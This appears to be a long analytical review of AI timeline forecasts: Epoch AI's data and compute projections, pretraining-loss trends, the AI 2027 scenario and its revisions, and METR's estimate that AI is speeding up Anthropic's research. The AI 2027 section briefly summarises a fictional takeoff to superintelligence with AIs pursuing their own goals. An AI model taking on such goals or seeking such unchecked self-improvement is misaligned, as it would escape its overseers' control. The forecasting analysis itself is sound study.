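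The same article contains a conditional forecast, that high-quality text will run out in about 2024, and an unconditional one, that data will probably not slow AI much for at least 18 years. The two are compatible, but a reader who remembered only the date would have expected a slowdown that Epoch AI's own staff thought unlikely.

### Why the date moved to 2028

In 2024, the median year in the earlier forecast, Epoch AI published a new estimate that the effective stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to be using all of this text in about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

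Most of the change came from two experimental results published in 2023. The earlier study had modelled high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which gave about 10 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues then found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated text. Because there is far more web text, Epoch AI raised its estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times and learn nearly as much each time, which raised the effective stock by another two to five times. Together these corrections raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, and Epoch AI's other changes in method presumably account for the rest.

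The 2022 study had named the first of these possibilities, listing learned methods for extracting high-quality text from low-quality sources among the ways its forecast might fail. The forecasters had therefore already marked the assumption that failed as doubtful, and they corrected it themselves after other researchers had done the experiments.

Increasing the estimated stock of training data about 30-fold delayed the projected date by only four years. This implies that demand was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, since 2.3 to the fourth power is close to 30. At that rate, a threefold error in the stock moves the date by only about 16 months, so a projection like this can be badly wrong about its main input and still be off by no more than a few years.

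How developers use text matters almost as much as how much of it exists. Under the Chinchilla laws, developers should train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Many instead "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than this. The smaller model does slightly worse for the same training compute but is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of ten.

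Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If a developer raises the ratio of tokens to parameters a hundredfold and keeps compute the same, the model has a tenth of the parameters and needs ten times the text. With demand growing 2.3 times a year, this would exhaust the supply of text about 2.7 years sooner. That agrees with Epoch AI's results, which put exhaustion in 2027 if developers overtrain by a factor of five and in 2025 if they overtrain by a factor of 100. In Epoch AI's simple model of developers' revenues and costs, overtraining by up to 100 times might be the most profitable choice.

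The date of 2028 therefore depends on a commercial decision as well as on the amount of text in the world. Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could hold the amount of text fixed and add parameters. Epoch AI estimated that this could be worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off. It thought progress beyond 2030 would then need new methods, which it expected developers to find.

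### Data in 2026

By 2026 developers were overtraining their models, which brings forward the date when training data runs out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained. Developers who overtrained this much would have used up the stock of data in about 2025, according to Epoch AI's 2024 figures. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has nevertheless kept improving, and OpenAI's improved unusually fast in 2026.

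Patel and Han tested how much of the past improvement came from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these models used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text too. They also cite evidence that training on the same text dozens of times works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. This limits one of the two corrections that moved the date to 2028.

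One way around a shortage of training data is synthetic data, text that AI systems write for training other AI systems. In 2024 Epoch AI left it out of its estimate of the data stock because it had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Patel and Han write that the leading companies now obviously use it widely. They did not test whether it can enlarge a training set without making the model worse. They argue that pretraining progress will stall if it can't, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

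Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage, because it needs good tasks rather than more human prose. After pretraining, a model attempts large numbers of tasks, many of which a program can grade, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

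But reinforcement learning also increases the demand for text. A model has to produce many attempts, so developers want one that is cheap to run. Patel and Han give this as a reason for overtraining, which requires more text.

None of this refutes the estimate of 300 trillion tokens, and the text may still run out around 2028. The inference that AI progress would then slow is weaker, and the 2022 study presented it only as a possibility. Its 20% forecast for 2040 is still unresolved.

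### Compute up to 2030

In its other 2024 projection, on computing power, Epoch AI found that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip production as the tightest limits. The data projection is compatible with this. Epoch AI calculated that 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, and developers could easily reach a run four times larger by adding parameters.

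Like Cotra's model, this projection is about what some developer could do, not whether one will want to. Epoch AI addressed the second question in its 2025 report on AI in 2030, where it considered reasons why growth might depart from the trend, including shortages of data, power or money, and a decision by companies to move computing power from training to inference.

Within weeks of GPT-5's release in August 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released that February. Forecasters who extended the compute trend from one flagship model to the next had assumed, usually without saying so, that each model would take more compute than the last.

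There are two accounts of why it happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. On this account, OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Both accounts could be true, but they imply different forecasts. If OpenAI found a better use for its chips, it may go on using them that way, whereas if it failed for technical reasons, it will probably try again, and the trend may catch up quickly once it succeeds.

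GPT-5 did not show that the 2030 figure was out of reach. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at about five times a year since 2020. The largest run it lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ takes another factor of 400. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that gives:

- at 5x a year (the trend since 2020), early 2029
- at 3x a year, the end of 2030
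- at 2.5x a year, early 2032

The last of these rates matters because growth in chip sales has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

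In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. That earlier estimate isn't directly comparable with the nine-month doubling time, which is for the capacity added each quarter. The comparison with 2023 is better evidence of a slowdown, though some slowdown was to be expected because 2023 was an exceptional year.

Even if chip sales slow, the largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers start from a small share of the world's AI chips. If the largest run grows fivefold each year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, its share has to double every year, or the run has to last twice as long, which can't continue indefinitely. So far the largest sites have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since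 August 2024.

Spending on compute is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because each dollar also buys more computation every year, these growth rates are enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 if they continue and training keeps its share of spending. But companies have less room to keep increasing spending than they did. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings or borrow, so the forecast would depend on the availability of credit as well as on engineering.

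### From compute growth to time horizon

The compute projections don't show how much a slowdown would delay AI's abilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker offer one estimate, using a model in which the time horizon grows in proportion to compute.

Because the horizon in this model depends only on effective compute, its growth rate is the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency, multiplied by a sensitivity that they write as a derivative and that can be called s:

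horizon growth = s × (training compute growth + algorithmic growth)

Next they take an equation that economists use for the production of ideas. More computing power for experiments speeds up research, while each advance may make the next one harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic growth settles at a fixed multiple, r, of its growth. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, everything on the right-hand side grows in step:

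horizon growth = s × (1 + r) × research compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues infer from the steady growth of both the horizon and compute that s was constant from 2019 to 2025, and they assume it will stay constant.

They estimate s at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's r. With these values, doubling research compute lengthens the horizon by about 37% through larger training runs and by another 35% through better algorithms, or about 85% in all. A forecaster who counted only the size of training runs would miss nearly half of the effect, which comes through research.

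This makes their model less vulnerable to a smaller training run like GPT-5's. In one check, they assume training is only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so one smaller run hardly changes the total. It would matter more if companies kept moving compute from training to experiments, or from both to serving customers.

The delays they derived for a one-month horizon, four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%, depend on OpenAI's spending projection, which runs only to 2030. They assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–30 rate and that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had since 2018. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is always behind the 50% horizon, so more of its progress toward one month comes after compute growth slows. The same applies to any milestone that is further off.

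The delay could be even longer if s falls as compute grows. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, to match the flattening they had seen in the largest models, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. A modest change in the shape of one curve, which they estimated from only 30 data points, therefore matters about as much as the compute slowdown.

### What the exclusion leaves out

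Whitfill and colleagues say in the abstract, and again in the derivation, that they exclude a software-only singularity. They exclude it because they treat experimental compute as the only input to research, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference.

An appendix relaxes this assumption by adding human researchers. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. With that growth included, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues reasonably conclude that including staff changes the result little.

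The same equation gives a very different result if AI systems supply the labour. Suppose research compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the same as the horizon, and its growth rate then halves. With the appendix's values, the horizon would keep growing at its old pace if research labour grew by a factor of about 5.5 a year. No company can hire people that fast, but AI labour might grow that fast, because a company can run more copies of a model and each new model may be better than the last. But the equation lets labour substitute for compute fairly easily. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra labour would help much less, and the seven-year delay would be closer to the truth.

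Whitfill later worked on the case that his paper had left out. In July 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, he and Tom Cunningham presented a new paper that models how AI might speed up AI research and whether that feedback could sustain itself.

The other premise, steady growth of the horizon, came into doubt earlier. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Compute growth had not yet begun to slow, and OpenAI's projection has it slowing only from about 2028, so the seven-year delay itself remains untested. But if capability growth can speed up without a matching rise in compute, a constant s is harder to defend.

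### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data more directly relevant to the exclusion. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported the log-perplexity of the company's models and argued that AI companies should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The model's score is the average loss over every token in a test text. OpenAI took its test text from its own code, which it had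 held out of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, covering 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The best fit with two straight lines had a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability OpenAI's best models assigned to the correct next token, as a geometric average, rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

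The ratio is less certain than a single figure implies, because the steep line covers less than a year. A Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is also high partly because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for almost three years, so any recovery looks large by comparison.

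This is the basis of gw's objection to METR's analysis. A model known as Spud appeared in about March 2026, close to the break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had already accumulated. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on and thinks METR should have included it.

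The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Mowshowitz doubts that the tokenization change explains the curve's shape, though he notes OpenAI's admission that the test text is small. The change also came almost two years before the break, so by itself it could distort the earlier line more easily than the later one.

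Data from a second company would help distinguish a general speed-up from one company's recovery. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept improving in the years when OpenAI's was flat. This supports gw's explanation for at least part of OpenAI's break. But the two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

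Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, show no matching break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that progress in this can raise test results while barely changing the loss. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning before 2026, pretraining contributed more afterwards, and overall progress stayed fairly steady. The hypothesis is unconfirmed, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

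For Whitfill and colleagues' model, the cause of the fall in loss matters more than its size. If OpenAI only trained with much more compute, their equations would predict the fall. They would also predict it if the company finally applied a backlog of human research, except that the model has no term for two-year delays. The fall would count against the exclusion of a software-only speed-up only if AI systems found the improvements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides separate evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Based on what the companies have published, the assumption of a steady trend has failed, while the exclusion of a software-only speed-up is in doubt but not refuted.

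Even if AI researchers contributed a great deal, progress might not continue without more chips. Many improvements to algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If many techniques are like this, some apparent progress in algorithms is a result of growing compute and would fade if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show it.

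Raschka has asked OpenAI for the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models fell on the line through the earlier ones, more compute would explain the break. If they fell well below it, algorithms or data must have improved unusually fast, and it would still be unclear how much of that work AI systems had done.

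## The AI 2027 scenario and its published revisions

AI 2027, one of the best-known forecasts with specific dates, also centers on how much AI already contributes to AI research. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 as a detailed story in which AI overtakes human ability in 2027. The group has since graded the story's first predictions and revised its forecasts four times. The first revision moved the dates later, largely because the group had come to expect AI to help less with AI research. The most recent moved them much earlier, after METR reported that AI was helping far more than the group's model had predicted.

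### What the story predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AIs able to speed up its own research. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story branches into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and repeated the process.

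AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. It explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is more likely than not to arrive in 2029 or later.

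Writing a scenario one period at a time also tends to make its events happen too fast. If a scenario has ten consecutive steps, each step might most likely take two months but average three because of occasional long delays. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will have the sequence end after 20 months, but it will probably take closer to 30.

Individual details were even less likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs in the story end up with. The story is therefore best read as a conditional forecast, a guess at how events would unfold if AI arrived that early. The team published its numerical forecasts separately, as supplements.

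### Time horizons and titotal's objection

One of those supplements forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the simpler of its methods, which extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for such a coder. The team adjusted the trend to allow for the horizon to keep doubling about every four months, as it had since 2024, instead of every seven, and for each doubling to take less time than the one before. It also assumed that AIs would speed up research before they became superhuman coders. The story was nearly finished before METR published its data, so the plot was not based on the trend, though the trend supports the dates.

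The second adjustment makes growth "superexponential", and it has a strong effect on the date. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts. Growing from 15 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes 28 months on this curve. If the horizon starts at 15 seconds instead, it takes 36 months. A sixtyfold difference in what AI can do today moves the date by only eight months. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the same difference would move it by 27.

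In 2025, the blogger titotal criticised this part of the model, arguing that neither the data nor the theory justified the curve, and also criticised its handling of early speed-ups in research. The group defended the curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings should get easier at some point. An updated version therefore delayed the acceleration until horizons were longer, though the group was unsure of this shape too. The objection to the curve was a good one, because the assumed curve largely determines the date when a forecast hardly depends on its starting measurement. The group said that some of titotal's points had helped it build the model's replacement.

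### The December 2025 model

That replacement, the AI Futures Model, makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of the calendar. It also forecasts a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new model predicts full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the April 2025 model did, in significant part because it uses a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

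Such speed-ups shorten the wait for every later milestone. If a company is 36 months of ordinary research away from automated coding, an average speed-up of 1.5x cuts the wait to 24 months, but one of 1.2x cuts it only to 30. The group had changed its view of how AI ability feeds back into research. That view is part of the model's structure, so rerunning the old model with newer chip data would not have produced this revision.

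With the new model, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

### Grading the first year

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario with what happened in 2025. It gives numerical predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the pace was about 0.33x.

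The overall result was about 65%. The group averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where events were mostly on schedule, and it did not want them to dominate. This choice is reasonable, since the group is mostly uncertain about what a given amount of compute can achieve, but it changes the dates a good deal.

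To turn a multiplier into a date, the group stretches the story's calendar. AI 2027 has its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, running from the start of 2027 to the end, which is about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace:

- 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027
- 33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

At 84%, the takeoff would run from spring 2027 to mid-2028. Both calculations assume the pace stays constant. The group expected growth in training compute and in companies' staff to slow, so it moved its takeoff estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 it corrected the 65% figure to about 75%.

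A single multiplier also hides how much the accuracy of the story's predictions varied. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04x the pace of a run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve on a graph that the group had shared in 2025, which turned out to contain an error.

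AI was also contributing less to research than the scenario had predicted. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. How much AI helps research matters most for a takeoff, but the evidence on it was poor. In a controlled trial by METR, developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, while Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI doubled their coding speed.

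### Two revisions towards earlier dates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the first of that year's revisions, came out in April and changed two inputs. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

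By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's faster doubling time cuts 19 months from the time needed to reach the required 80% horizon, and lowering that requirement from three years to one cuts another six. This assumes that the horizon starts at one hour and doubles steadily, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years then takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Reaching one year takes 44 months at the new rate.

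The two changes also relied on different kinds of evidence. The doubling time came from METR's measurements, whereas Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. It gave a little weight to continued predictions from researchers at AI companies that research would soon be automated.

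In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive. Nobody knew what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about whether growth in time horizons was superexponential, and different answers gave vastly different dates. This was much of what titotal had objected to a year earlier.

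They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They preferred uplift. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and 20x for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

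log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

which gives May 2028.

The 20x figure for an Automated Coder is easier to defend than a time horizon of one or three years, but the current uplift is hard to measure. METR had found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study, but considered this too low because developers who relied on AI were reluctant to take part if it meant working without it. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average of 4x. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stayed the same, an uplift of 1.2x would move the date to about May 2029, and 4x would move it to autumn 2027.

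The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to other researchers, including Lifland.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and all three feed into the same model, so the agreement is weak evidence.

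| Revision | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster horizon growth; for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement too |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding uplift and revenue added |

The August update also clarified that these forecasts assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. The uncertainty was wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070. A new comparison with AI 2027 estimated that real-world progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

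### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

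Most of the public evidence is one curve, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

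The result also depends on the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no change in the rate of progress before or after it. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models' scores rule out that possibility.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers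 and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, thought it more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

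### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

In November Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate AI's contribution to the acceleration at 1.7x. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74x. The same calculation converts METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x into 1.2x to 2.4x.

They calculated that a 1.7x speed-up in overall AI progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. Overall progress depends on growth in training compute as well as on algorithms, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the scenario's, in which AI speeds up software research 1.9x by the end of 2026. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a 1.7x overall speed-up requires algorithms to improve about 2.1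 to 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the 1.9x the scenario reaches by the end of the year.

This was unlikely under the group's model. In its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, then less than three months old, the probability of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7x in November 2026 was below 4%.

The new forecast is for a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would sooner rely entirely on its AIs than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. By November all of them thought it likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They used several methods:

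| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AIs' "research taste" (their judgement about what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
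| Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity occurs | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method filters simulated futures from the AI Futures Model. The model draws a value for each uncertain input from a distribution, simulates the future with those values, and repeats this many times. The group kept the distributions unchanged, discarded every simulated future that did not show an acceleration of 1.7x in November 2026, and took the median of the rest.

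### Whether filtering can rescue the model

Filtering is a sound way to correct input error. If the model has the right structure and its input distributions include the true values, the runs that match the observation should have more realistic inputs and predict better than the full set. A single surprise also doesn't refute a model, since outcomes with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

It does count against the model, though, and filtering leaves that out. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model's structure beforehand and gave the other 20% to some rival in which a 1.7x acceleration had a 30% chance. After the observation, confidence in the model should fall to

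(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.35

The filtered date of February 2027 assumes the model is right, and the forecaster now thinks the model is probably wrong. The 80% and 30% are invented, but any rival model that made the observation much more likely would have a similar effect.

Filtering also treats 1.7x as a fact. Someone who trusted the 4% should have doubted METR's estimate. A 4% probability means prior odds of 24 to 1 against an acceleration that large, so the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with the acceleration as without it to make the odds even. The public part of METR's report is hardly that strong, since other ways of analysing the data brought the figure down to 1.1. By accepting 1.7x, the group showed more trust in METR than in its own model. That may well have been right, but it weakens the case for relying on the same model for the next forecast.

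The surviving runs can be checked in other ways because they predict more than the acceleration. In the median run, AIs already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If actual AIs did not, the runs match the acceleration for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues made one such check by also requiring runs to match their estimate of a 1.2x acceleration in May. This moved the dates later because the typical surviving run had been accelerating faster than the two estimates together imply.

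The group's update considers why the AI Futures Model was wrong, looking at both different parameter values and changes to the model itself. The group does not claim that filtering is enough to fix the model. The first possible explanation it lists concerns coding by AIs that are close to the Automated Coder level. The group calls the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of its extrapolations suggests a problem with the model's structure. For METR's figures to be right, each additional point on the capabilities index must recently have added more to research speed than the previous one did. One obvious possible cause is the change made in December 2025, when the group reduced the help it expected from AI before coding was fully automated. That change was a large part of why the forecast dates moved 3 to 5 years later, and the November evidence suggests that the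 original model was closer on this point.

The group could also have noticed sooner. Mowshowitz points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The dispute is mostly about labour and compute, and a simple economic model of research helps explain why. In the model, which Cotra uses, research progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays on trend, doubling the speed of research requires labour to be four times as fast, because research speed grows only with the square root of labour speed. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore requires a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x. Ideas also get harder to find as research accelerates, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10x.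 Anthropic's staff reported 12x in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about what they imply. He argues that Anthropic's experimental compute has probably not stayed on trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, growing experimental compute at twice its usual level would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI.

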